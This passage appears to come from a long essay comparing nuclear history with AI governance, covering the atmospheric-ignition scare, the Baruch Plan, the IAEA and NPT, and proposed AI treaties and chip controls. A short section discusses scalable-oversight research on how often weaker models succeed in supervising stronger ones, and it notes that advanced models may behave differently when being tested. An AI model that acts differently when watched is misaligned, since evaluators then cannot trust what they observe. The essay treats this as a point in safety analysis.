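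Ord argues that safety research has to happen alongside the development of more powerful AI systems. Some people have suggested leaving it until just before those systems reach general intelligence, but Ord objects that even a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos would leak its key ideas within about two months to two years. Its rivals would then be close behind, leaving it almost no time for safety work.

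The conclusion seems right, but the nuclear case supports it less well than Ord suggests. Most estimates are that the spies saved the Soviet Union one to two years. Although the ideas leaked quickly, the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the Americans, because it was short of uranium and had to build the plants. In AI, the delay between learning an idea and using it depends on how much compute a rival has, and there may be hardly any delay if a thief takes the model weights. Ord also admits that Soviet spying may have been unusually successful, because many of the spies were communists who wanted to help a wartime ally.

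Secrecy can also damage an organisation's own deliberation and the trust it needs to cooperate with others, a point Hatz takes from a study by Zaidi and Dafoe. In 1942 the bomb scientists had a question that affected everyone on Earth, but they could not ask outside physicists to check their work.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

That summer Robert Oppenheimer led a small group studying the idea of a hydrogen bomb. Teller noticed that an atomic explosion would be hotter than anything that had ever happened on Earth, perhaps hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air or hydrogen nuclei in the sea. The reaction might then spread around the planet. Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to inform his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton recalled thinking it better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

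Further calculations soon convinced the group, including Teller, that it couldn't happen. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the case in a Los Alamos report, LA-602, dated 1946. By then several atomic bombs had exploded and the atmosphere was still there, but the report also considered much larger ones. Its reasoning resembles the reasoning about whether a damp log will burn:

1. A fire spreads only if the burning part heats the next part enough to burn as well.
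2. Very hot air would gain energy whenever two nitrogen nuclei fused.
3. It would also lose energy, mostly as radiation escaping from the hot region.
4. If the losses are larger than the gains at every temperature, any hot patch cools down and the fire goes out.

The three physicists didn't know exactly how readily nitrogen fuses, so they assumed a very high rate. Even at that rate, they calculated that energy would be lost faster than the reaction produced it. They concluded that a spreading reaction was not a realistic danger, but they thought further work was highly desirable because the argument was complicated and the experimental data were poor.

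LA-602 contains no probability. The quoted figure of three in a million comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 after interviewing Compton. In Buck's version, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been greater than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. The number therefore seems to have been both a limit and an estimate. No known calculation produces it. Hans Bethe, who did much of the checking in 1942, later insisted that there had never been any chance of ignition. In his memoir, published three years before Buck's article, Compton wrote only that the scientists needed a firm and reliable conclusion before going ahead. Buck may have misunderstood him, or Compton may have been trying to express "negligible" as a number for a general reader.

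### Castle Bravo and the chance of a wrong calculation

In the Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons (Ord gives 5), but the actual yield was 15. The fuel contained lithium-6 and lithium-7, and the designers had assumed that only the lithium-6 would contribute. But fast neutrons in the explosion also split the lithium-7, producing more fuel for fusion. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

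Ord uses this test to question the 1942 check. American bomb scientists had spent much longer on the Bravo calculation, with more knowledge of fusion, and had still missed an important reaction. Before risking the planet we would want the chance of a major error to be under 1 percent, and Bravo makes that hard to believe. Ord and two colleagues had already put the general point as a formula:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the calculation is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

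Suppose that Buck's figure of three in a million is the chance of disaster if the calculation is sound, that there is a 1 percent chance the calculation is flawed, and that the chance of disaster if it is flawed is also 1 percent. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a risk of one in ten thousand, more than thirty times Buck's figure. Below a certain point, a smaller calculated risk adds almost no reassurance, because most of the remaining risk is that someone made a mistake.

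The formula is correct, but Bravo is weaker evidence about 1942 than Ord suggests. The Bravo designers made a best estimate, which could easily have been too high or too low. The physicists who studied the atmosphere made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, so only a larger mistake could have changed their conclusion. Bravo does show that very able people can leave out a whole reaction, and pessimistic assumptions about the reactions they include don't protect against one they omit.

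Ord suggests that a project in this position could appoint a "red team" to make the strongest case for stopping, and could have a separate group analyse the problem from scratch. Neither precaution would have required a proper outside review, which wartime secrecy ruled out in 1942. The German side seems to have been more casual. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, recalled asking the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might run out of control, and getting no final answer. Hitler joked that the scientists might some day set the globe on fire.

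### The "Compton constant" for AI

In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark proposed that AI companies calculate the risk of superintelligence, as Compton's colleagues had done for the bomb. Each company would publish a "Compton constant", the probability that people lose control of the system it is building. Tegmark's own estimate was about 90 percent. He told the *Guardian* that it wasn't enough for companies to feel good about the risk. He hoped that if several of them arrived at similar figures, governments would find the will to agree on international safety rules.

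Tegmark and three colleagues had tried to lay some groundwork in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). They had weaker AI models supervise stronger ones in four kinds of game, such as finding a flaw hidden in a computer program, and rated the models' skill as chess players are rated. They then calculated how often a chain of supervisors would succeed against a far more capable model. The gap in skill was as wide as that between two chess players when the stronger wins about ten points for every one the weaker wins. Supervision would succeed about 52 percent of the time in debates and between 9 and 14 percent of the time in the other games.

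These figures depend on the games and on the size of the gap, so they can't be used as the probability that a real system escapes. Nobody knows how large the gap would be in practice or whether a company would rely on only one line of defence.

The atmosphere calculation was possible because energy is conserved. Physicists could list the ways hot air gains and loses energy, assume the worst about the one they hadn't measured, and compare the totals. Researchers can't name a comparable quantity that has to stay below some threshold for an AI model to remain under control, and they can't work out from its weights how it will act in every untested situation. Unlike nitrogen, an advanced model may also behave differently when it is being tested.

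A published Compton constant would therefore be a judgement expressed as a number, rather like Buck's three in a million. If a company published a low number without its reasoning, the number would mainly be good publicity. With the reasoning, it could still be useful, because outsiders could challenge the assumptions and somebody would have to explain a tenfold difference between two companies' figures.

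### The Manhattan Project as a model

For its first three years, the American bomb effort was small and slow, unlike the fast, state-led programme with an enormous budget that people usually mean when they call for a Manhattan Project for AI. A small committee ran it under Lyman Briggs, who filed the MAUD report away without showing it to the scientists. In 1941 Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had responded to it. In September 1942 the government gave the work top priority, with General Leslie Groves in charge, and spent more than a hundred times as much in the next three years as in the previous three.

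Even so, Ord's figures for the cost of the bomb look small beside what AI companies now spend. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of roughly $740 billion for the year.

| | US bomb programme, 1939 to 1945 | The four companies, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $1.83 billion, roughly $40 billion today | About $740 billion in one year |
| Share of US GDP | 0.4% in the peak year | Equivalent to a little over 2% |
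| Staff | 125,000 at the peak, about 500,000 over time | About two million, most of them not working on AI |
| Who pays | The government | Investors, lenders and customers |

At this rate the four companies spend the cost of the whole bomb programme about every three weeks. Some of the money goes to other things and some is spent abroad, but the comparison would hold even after a large correction. Money is probably what AI development least needs from a government. It wasn't the main constraint in the 1940s either. Scientific work took only 8 percent of the Manhattan Project's budget, and Ord argues that no country could have found many more first-rate scientists at any price.

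Private ownership is another obstacle. In *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, Poneman (2024) considers it already too late for governments to monopolise AI. The legal commentary site CAFE complains that the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to build an AI platform for science, involves private partners on commercial terms that the government has yet to settle. The Manhattan Project, by contrast, produced a government-owned bomb for a war that Congress had declared.

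Gibbons thinks that analysts have examined the Manhattan Project framing too little and that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She thinks Washington needs to create time and space to deal with the many threats from advanced AI, and a crash programme reduces both. A crash programme also makes building the system the end goal, while most of the harm Gibbons fears comes after release. A state programme could offer some things that companies can't, such as secrecy backed by law and the power to make domestic rivals stop competing. But a government could use that power to slow the work down as easily as to speed it up.

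Supporters can reply that being first matters. *Reflections on Making the Atomic Bomb* argues that without the Manhattan Project the bomb would have come several years later, probably in several countries at once. That may be true, but the American monopoly lasted only four years. Supporters are also likely to underestimate the cost. The MAUD report estimated that a plant making ten uranium bombs a year would cost $20 million, and the American plants cost more than forty times that.

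The race is the most awkward part of the model. Germany gave up on a large bomb programme in 1942, but the Americans didn't know. Ord is surprised by how little they spied on the Germans. One result, he writes, was that by mid-1943 some leading American scientists were so worried that Germany might poison Allied food with reactor waste that they began working out how to do it themselves. They stopped when further analysis suggested that the Germans were unlikely to try.

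Ord still considers the race reasonable given what people knew, and it is hard to disagree. Otto Frisch, one of the two physicists whose memorandum started the British programme, later said that some German had very probably had the same idea. In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) finds such reasons eerily similar to those of today's AI developers, and concludes that superintelligence will very likely be built if it is feasible. But fear of Germany doesn't explain why the work continued after Germany surrendered. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944, after learning there was no German bomb to beat, and almost nobody followed him.

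### The Franck Report and the scientists' loss of influence

In 1941 President Roosevelt restricted nuclear policy to a small group of senior officials. Vannevar Bush, his chief science adviser, told the atomic scientists not to consider or suggest policy. Ord calls this a large mistake, because the scientists were thinking harder about the weapon's consequences than the politicians were.

Some of them did it anyway. In June 1945 a committee at the project's Chicago laboratory, under the physicist James Franck and with Szilárd as a member, wrote a report for the secretary of war. The argument of the Franck Report went roughly as follows:

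1. The United States could not keep its lead for long, since the basic science was widely known.
2. Only an international agreement could then prevent an arms race.
3. A surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust that such an agreement required.
4. The government should therefore first demonstrate the bomb to other countries in a desert or on a barren island.

The report came too late, because a committee of senior officials had already recommended, at the start of June, that the United States use the bomb against Japan without warning. The committee's scientific advisers, Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton, considered a harmless demonstration but reluctantly decided that no demonstration would end the war. In July Szilárd and 69 others from the project signed a petition asking the president to publish the full surrender terms and give Japan a chance to accept them, but it never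 reached him. According to Ord, its main effect was to make Groves move against Szilárd and dismiss many of the signatories.

Opinion pieces about AI use these events in opposite ways. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) argues that the scientists had considerable influence and therefore a heavy responsibility. An earlier article on the same site opposes a Manhattan Project for AI and stresses how wartime secrecy suppressed the scientists' dissent. Both are right, but about different periods. In 1939 and 1940 a handful of physicists could get governments interested in a bomb or keep a crucial measurement out of print, but by 1945 the government owned the factories, the material and the weapons, and could ignore the scientists.

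Even Szilárd's early influence is easy to overrate. Ord credits him with doing the most to get the American government involved, through the letter to Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed in 1939. Grace found that the committee set up in response doesn't appear to have caused the later acceleration; Oliphant's visit probably mattered more.

On this evidence, AI researchers who want a say in how governments use their work would do better to set conditions before a state programme begins than to write a report near the end of one. Good forecasting wouldn't make up for the delay. The Franck committee thought other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the committee's report.

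## Case histories of international control, from the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and after

The Franck committee wrote in June 1945 that only an international agreement could prevent a nuclear arms race. Governments spent the next year and a half discussing one, but every plan failed, including some that would have put the most dangerous parts of the world's atomic industry under international ownership. In 1957 governments settled for a much weaker body, the International Atomic Energy Agency, and in 1968 they opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature. Unlike the failed plans, the agreements that lasted placed most of their restrictions on countries other than the strongest. This is a problem for anyone who wants to copy them for AI, because the most capable models belong to companies in the strongest countries.

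### Bohr's appeals to Churchill and Roosevelt

Niels Bohr had doubted that physicists could keep fission secret, and by 1944 he thought openness was the only way to avoid an arms race. He met Churchill in May and Roosevelt in August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start negotiating. As Zaidi and Dafoe recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), his memorandum to Roosevelt asked for a full exchange of information and some guarantee of common security. It left out how inspections would work and what would happen to existing factories and bombs.

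Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt thinking he had impressed the president, but according to Zaidi and Dafoe, he had mostly led Roosevelt to wonder whether Bohr was a security risk. In September Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to keep the project secret and to make sure Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians.

Roosevelt's science advisers had similar ideas to Bohr's. That same month, Vannevar Bush and James Conant told the secretary of war that other countries could catch up within four years. They suggested sharing all the science, keeping only manufacturing and military details secret, and sending inspectors through an international organisation.

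### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report

In November 1945 Bush proposed an agreement in stages. Countries would first share basic science, then admit inspectors, and the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only at the end. The secretary of state, James Byrnes, had hoped the bomb would win concessions from the Soviets. It hadn't, so he took a version of Bush's plan to Moscow in December. Stalin agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, and the General Assembly created it in January 1946, less than six months after Hiroshima.

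The Americans then needed a detailed proposal. Byrnes gave the job to a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. A group of consultants led by Robert Oppenheimer did most of the thinking. Their reasoning, published in March 1946, went roughly like this:

1. Inspectors can't keep countries honest by themselves, because a country can do much of the work for a bomb in the name of peaceful energy. An agency that only policed others would also know too little to recognise new threats, a point that the Los Alamos National Laboratory mentions in its history of the report.
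2. An international Atomic Development Authority should therefore own every uranium mine and do all the dangerous work itself, including weapons research.
3. Countries could run their own laboratories and power stations under licence, using fuel that the authority had "denatured" so that nobody could make a bomb from it.
4. The authority would spread its plants among several countries. If the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their territory, no country would gain a decisive advantage.
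5. The United States would hand over its factories, its material and finally its bombs in phases.

The scheme made cheating much easier to recognise. Merely having an enrichment plant would break the rules, so inspectors would not have to guess what a government meant to do with it. But denaturing doesn't work, though the consultants believed it did, and without it the supposedly safe half of their industry would have been dangerous. They also gave no date on which the United States would stop making bombs.

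### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the plan at the UN. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas, so he rewrote the plan. He returned mining and refining to private companies, added a survey of Soviet uranium as an opening step, and demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, possibly including atomic attack. No Security Council member could veto the punishment.

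Baruch presented this on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a ban on atomic weapons instead.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the dangerous plants | International authority | International authority, with mines and refineries private | Each country |
| When the Americans give up their bombs | At the end, no date | At the end, after a survey of Soviet resources | Within three months |
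| Response to cheating | Early warning, then cooperation among the others | Punishment without a veto | Each country's own laws |
| Security Council veto | Not a central issue | Abolished for atomic matters | Kept |

Baruch made the veto the centre of his campaign, but Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and the secretary of commerce, Henry Wallace, told him that it hardly mattered. They pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war over it regardless of the Security Council's rules. By then Baruch had stressed the veto issue so much in public that he had little room to compromise.

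The order of the steps mattered far more. Wallace observed that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress. Baruch wanted information on both before the United States gave up anything, and could have called off the deal once he had it. *Pravda* asked why the Americans would be free to go on making bombs in the meantime. Gromyko's plan favored the Soviet Union just as heavily, since it would have disarmed the United States before anyone had checked on the Soviet Union.

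The commission voted on 30 December. Ten members supported Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The abstentions were enough to defeat the plan, because it still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that both sides had been negotiating mainly for propaganda since the middle of the year.

### Whether any plan could have succeeded

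Historians disagree about whether the American offer was sincere. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, a study published as the United States prepared for a second round of arms talks with the Soviet Union, treats it as an early and serious attempt at international control. Shane Maddock calls it an "obvious propaganda ploy". Barton Bernstein argued in 1974 that neither government would take the risks the other required. Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in autumn 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

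Zaidi and Dafoe think several causes were each enough to make the Baruch Plan fail. Better-informed negotiators would probably have failed too. Many American officials wanted to keep the bomb because their army was too small to defend Europe, and they expected the monopoly to last for years. Stalin had committed to building his own bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

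The hardest obstacle was inspection. Any inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have revealed where the Soviet atomic plants were, at a time when American planners had great difficulty finding targets to bomb. Stalin had reason to fear an attack. Several American generals favoured a preventive war, and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, better known as a pacifist, wanted the United States to threaten one. The Soviets didn't know that the Americans had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947.

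The argument that failure was overdetermined is persuasive, though, as Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge, the evidence is much better for Washington than for Moscow. If there was a missed chance, it was probably Bohr's proposal to approach the Soviet Union in 1944. Doing so would have given away little, because Soviet spies were already reporting on the project, and it would have come before the quarrels over Poland, Germany and Iran. But Stalin saw scientific exchange as a way to extract secrets, so even an early and generous offer might have achieved very little.

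RAND's *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance* (Boudreaux et al., 2025), as Hatz summarises it, concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the 1946 Baruch Plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. Its advice not to lock in one country's lead is sensible, but if Zaidi and Dafoe are right, a fairer plan would also have failed. Even a fair AI treaty would need a way for rivals to inspect each other without exposing themselves to attack or theft.

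### Atoms for Peace and the IAEA

President Eisenhower avoided these obstacles by asking for much less. In his Atoms for Peace speech of December 1953, he proposed that the nuclear powers each give some uranium and fissile material to a new agency, which would lend it to other countries for power stations, medicine and farming. No country would have to give up the bomb or let inspectors into a weapons plant. Eisenhower hoped that the contributions would slowly reduce the military stockpiles.

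The Soviet Union at first refused to discuss the idea without a ban on nuclear weapons. Its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, also pointed out that power reactors would produce plutonium and so spread the means of making bombs. The United States went ahead anyway and began signing agreements with individual countries. The Soviets, who would otherwise have been left out of a popular programme, dropped their condition and joined the talks. During the negotiations, India and others resisted strong inspections because they expected to be the ones inspected. Governments approved the IAEA's statute in October 1956, and it came into force the following July.

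The IAEA never became the important bank for fissile material that Eisenhower had planned, because countries preferred to get their fuel directly from a supplier. Its safeguards, originally a supporting part of the plan, became its most important work. Compared with the authority that Oppenheimer's group had imagined, the agency owned almost nothing and could inspect only what governments agreed to show it.

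Molotov was right about the plutonium, as India showed in 1974 when it tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

### The bargain behind the NPT

In 1958 Ireland began pressing for an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, and the UN General Assembly unanimously endorsed the idea in 1961. But the superpowers disagreed about West Germany. The United States was planning a NATO fleet that would carry nuclear missiles and have crews from several countries, and the Soviet Union would not sign anything that might give West German officers a share in controlling the missiles. In October 1964 China became the fifth country to test a nuclear weapon, which gave both superpowers a reason to worry that more countries would follow.

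After President Johnson let the plan for a shared NATO nuclear fleet lapse, negotiations went quickly. In August 1967 the two superpowers submitted identical drafts, leaving the article on inspections blank because they had not yet agreed on it. They opened the treaty for signature on 1 July 1968. It lets the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep their weapons but forbids them to transfer any. All other members must accept IAEA safeguards on their nuclear material.

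Countries without the bomb used their bargaining power to get stronger promises of peaceful nuclear technology and disarmament in return for joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They also limited the treaty to 25 years at first, with a conference every five years to review how well everyone was keeping it.

Boudreaux and colleagues attribute the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the superpowers' shared vulnerability, which did not exist in 1946, when only one side had the bomb. The explanation fits the dates, and the first limits on the superpowers' own missiles followed in 1972. However, the treaty also placed little burden on the superpowers, because all the obligations that inspectors could check fell on other countries.

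### Results, and the regime in 2026

About 190 states belong to the NPT, and most of them never tried to build a bomb. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* argues that there are few nuclear powers because the great majority of countries weighed the costs and benefits, decided against the bomb and kept to that decision.

Some countries have given up nuclear weapons or programmes to build them. Sweden ended its programme in the 1960s, Argentina and Brazil around 1990, and Libya in 2003. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine sent the Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia.

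Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built the bomb. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a member, and inspectors discovered the programme's full extent only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War.

It is hard to say how much of this the treaty caused. South Korea and Taiwan dropped their programmes largely because the United States, their protector, pressed them to. South Africa's government disarmed as the Cold War and its own rule were ending. The treaty probably helped by reassuring countries that their neighbours were holding back too, but an AI treaty would not be backed by half a century of American security guarantees.

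The regime is now in poor condition. Members failed to agree on a final document at the review conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026. New START has expired, so no treaty limits American and Russian arsenals. Even before that, a workshop summary from CGSR (2025), a research centre at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, described arms control as almost completely gone and reported rising concern that the bargain behind the NPT was close to collapse. The treaty remains in force because members extended it indefinitely in 1995, but the failed conferences suggest that many of them no longer think the five nuclear-weapon states are keeping their side of the bargain.

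In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. AI Frontiers cites the attacks as proof of how much even the prospect of a first nuclear weapon matters. Both plants were under IAEA safeguards at the time, and a government deciding whether to show inspectors its AI data centres might draw the same conclusion as Stalin.

### Four nuclear models for AI

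People who want international control of AI have proposed versions of nearly everything governments tried between 1946 and 1968.

| Proposal | Nuclear model | Mechanism | Step most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA for AI | The IAEA | Common tests and standards, later audits of data centres | Leading countries admitting inspectors |
| NPT for AI | The NPT and nuclear export controls | Only countries with approved rules can import advanced chips | Keeping outsiders from making their own chips |
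| Chips for Peace | Atoms for Peace | Members regulate AI, share its benefits and deny chips to outsiders | Offering benefits worth more than independence |
| International monopoly | The Acheson-Lilienthal Report | One international body does all the dangerous work | The leader giving up its lead |

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives the most detailed version of the first two. National AI safety institutes would test frontier models together, agree on safeguards at international summits and gradually turn into an International AI Agency. The agency would first monitor whether countries followed the safeguards and later try out inspections of data centres. Like the IAEA, it would promote the technology as well as police it.

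The early steps look feasible, since testing models together requires little from governments. The nuclear precedent is not much help with inspection, because the IAEA spends most of its effort on countries without the bomb, whereas an AI agency would have to start with the United States and China, where the largest developers are. Their position is more like that of the superpowers in 1946 than that of Sweden in 1968. An article published by the think tank CIRSD defends nuclear governance as a model and argues that Washington should lead on AI governance without monopolising it. But leading on nuclear governance was easier for Washington because the inspectors mostly went to other countries.

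Belfield's NPT for AI, the Secure Chips Agreement, would help the agency enforce its standard for regulating frontier AI by barring countries that failed to meet it from importing the most advanced chips. Each chip would be listed in a registry under a unique identity, and auditors would track it between owners. Belfield points out that many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. This makes chips easier to control than uranium, but excluded countries would have a strong reason to build their own chip industry, and China is already doing so.

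Belfield also assumes that more compute will keep producing better models. If better algorithms produced the improvements instead, denying chips would achieve less. The political assumption has held up less well. In September 2024 Belfield described American reporting rules for large training runs as a first step that would create pressure for the next, but President Trump revoked the executive order behind them four months later.

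Emery-Xu and colleagues propose a gentler "NPT+", which Hatz describes as a mix of limited spread of advanced AI, rules on its use, and shared benefits. Monitoring would be less intrusive, but this would make cheating easier, so the system would depend even more on members wanting it to work.

Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" asks members to regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and restrict non-members' access to essential inputs. The promise to share benefits is the hardest to make credible. A supplier can share the hardware, as Canada did with its reactor, but it then loses control of how the recipient uses it. If it instead offers access to models over the internet, the recipient would know that the supplier could cut off access at any time.

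Governments outside the leading group are already asking for more than access. At an AI safety summit in Barbados in November 2026, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, and participants proposed regional pools of AI chips. Sharing AI this way would be expensive, and members worried about the spread of dangerous AI would dislike it.

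An international monopoly would go further than any of these. Emery-Xu and colleagues revive the idea from the Acheson-Lilienthal Report and admit that it would require countries to give up much of their sovereignty. A monopoly would remove the need to inspect many competing developers, just as the plan from Oppenheimer's group removed the need to judge what each country's enrichment plant was for. But someone has to move first, and the leader has the most to lose. Private ownership makes it even harder to transfer the technology to an international body. Belfield's alternative is a joint project led by the United States and its allies, which would later negotiate with their rivals, but those rivals would probably see it much as Stalin saw the Baruch Plan.

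*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes chips designed not to work in training runs above a set size, along with a global chip registry and limits on production. It presents the NPT as one of its models, but the proposal is in one way closer to Gromyko's, because a pause would bind everyone, including whoever is ahead. Unlike Gromyko's proposal, it deals mostly with checking compliance. The paper doesn't assume that the political will for a pause exists, and nothing in nuclear history suggests that good technical plans create it.

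Whether any nuclear model fits depends on the kind of AI. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) considers a nuclear-style structure suitable if AI poses serious risks, takes substantial resources to acquire, and depends on physical assets that others can monitor. Frontier training currently meets these conditions fairly well, but a published model that anyone can download does not. If AI is dangerous but easy to get, Vermeer thinks genetic engineering may be the better guide.

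### Guterres's deadline

Closing the Barbados summit on 23 November 2026, António Guterres urged UN members to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that this meant common baselines for frontier AI and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, Xinhua reported. His timetable is faster than any of these authors expect.

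The twelve years between Hiroshima and the founding of the IAEA make Guterres's one-year timeline seem hopeless, which is a little unfair. Nobody was negotiating seriously for much of that time, and the IAEA was founded only three and a half years after Eisenhower's speech. A framework is also a smaller undertaking than an agency. The superpowers argued for years over what the NPT should say, but once they had identical drafts, they needed less than a year to produce a treaty that countries could sign.

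A year could therefore be enough if the United States and China already wanted the same thing, but there is little sign that they do. Boudreaux and colleagues think a broad agreement is unlikely until the major powers share some idea of what a stable balance in AI would be and why restraint would benefit them.

The UN has so far been better at creating forums for discussion. According to a timeline from the UN Regional Information Centre, Guterres warned the General Assembly about AI in 2017, an advisory body called for global governance in 2023, and governments agreed on a mandate in 2024. A new scientific panel warned in June 2026 that AI could cause catastrophic harm. The UN created its atomic energy commission much faster, but it achieved nothing. Guterres's most realistic request may be for openness about serious incidents and near misses, because a country can report an accident without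 giving up any capability.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

Diplomats have been trying to agree on limits for autonomous weapons since 2014, when they first met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary bombs. A formal group of experts took over in 2017. In 2019 it agreed on eleven nonbinding guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons.

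In 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons by 2026. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution on the subject, with only Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. But the Geneva talks work by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement.

The convention's review conference in November 2026 was the obvious moment to start negotiating a treaty, but countries agreed only to more talks and made no firm commitment (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the 128 countries would keep talking until 2028 after Russia blocked formal negotiations. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) attributed the result to American as well as Russian opposition.

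The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons have not produced even a mandate to negotiate after twelve years, the same time it took to get from Hiroshima to the IAEA. Autonomous weapons ought to be an easier subject than frontier AI, since they are military, most governments want limits, and soldiers already use similar systems. Much as in 1946, the countries that object are among those that expect to gain from the weapons.

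Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons could leave the Geneva talks and write their own treaty. Campaigners did this for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008, after progress under the same convention had stalled. The landmine treaty greatly reduced the use of mines although the United States, Russia and China never joined, but Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left it because they fear a Russian attack. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons has no nuclear-armed members. A ban on autonomous weapons without the main military powers might still create a stigma, but it would not limit the armies most likely to use them in large numbers.

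### Whether agreement needs a disaster first

Hiroshima is the usual precedent for the common claim that governments will not control AI until it causes a catastrophe. Zaidi and Dafoe find some support for this. The bomb's destructiveness and the experience of a terrible war made people take seriously radical proposals that would normally have looked naive, but none of them succeeded. The bombing also led Stalin to speed up his own programme and Britain to restart its own, because it had demonstrated the weapon's power as well as its danger. An AI disaster could have the same effect if it came from an unusually effective cyberattack.

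Later shocks had more success, at least where the remedy was narrow.

| Event | Agreement that followed | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima and Nagasaki, 1945 | IAEA | 12 years |
| Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962 | Hotline between Washington and Moscow, ban on most nuclear tests | 8 and 10 months |
| China's first test, 1964 | NPT opens for signature | Under 4 years |
| India's first test, 1974 | Published export rules from the main suppliers | Under 4 years |
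| Chernobyl, 1986 | Conventions on reporting accidents and helping after them | 5 months |

Of the events in the table, only Hiroshima, Nagasaki and Chernobyl were disasters. The missile crisis was a near miss, and the two tests were bad news. The table also lists only successes, so it can't show how often a shock leads to nothing. For instance, fallout from the Castle Bravo test in 1954 caused worldwide protest, but the test ban came nine years later.

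Governments reached other agreements without a disaster first. They banned nuclear weapons in orbit in 1967, before anyone had stationed them there. In 1995 they banned lasers designed to blind soldiers, before armies had used them widely, and they did so under the same convention that has failed to produce a treaty on autonomous weapons. In both cases the major powers had decided they could do without the weapon.

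A disaster is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an agreement. It seems to help most when governments already agree on the remedy and nobody has to give up an advantage. Preparation also helps. Diplomats finished two conventions within five months of Chernobyl partly because the IAEA had already published guidelines on both subjects, and governments only had to make them binding. People who expect an accident to force an agreement on AI would therefore benefit from drafting it beforehand.

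## What can be verified: fissile material and AI chips measured against each other

Any AI treaty that governments draft before a disaster will need a way to check compliance. Panda and McKeon complain that AI thinkers confuse two kinds of nuclear verification. They describe the IAEA's task as detecting in good time that a country has diverted a significant amount of civilian nuclear material. Rivals who check each other's weapons must instead judge whether what they observe fits the agreed limits. Most proposals for chip registries and data centre inspections borrow from the IAEA. But an agreement between the United States and China, probably the one that matters most, would be between rivals who both intend to keep using the technology.

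### How inspectors account for nuclear material

The IAEA plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material that could be enough to make a bomb. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists these amounts, along with estimates of how long a well-prepared country would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts |
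|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 3 to 12 months |

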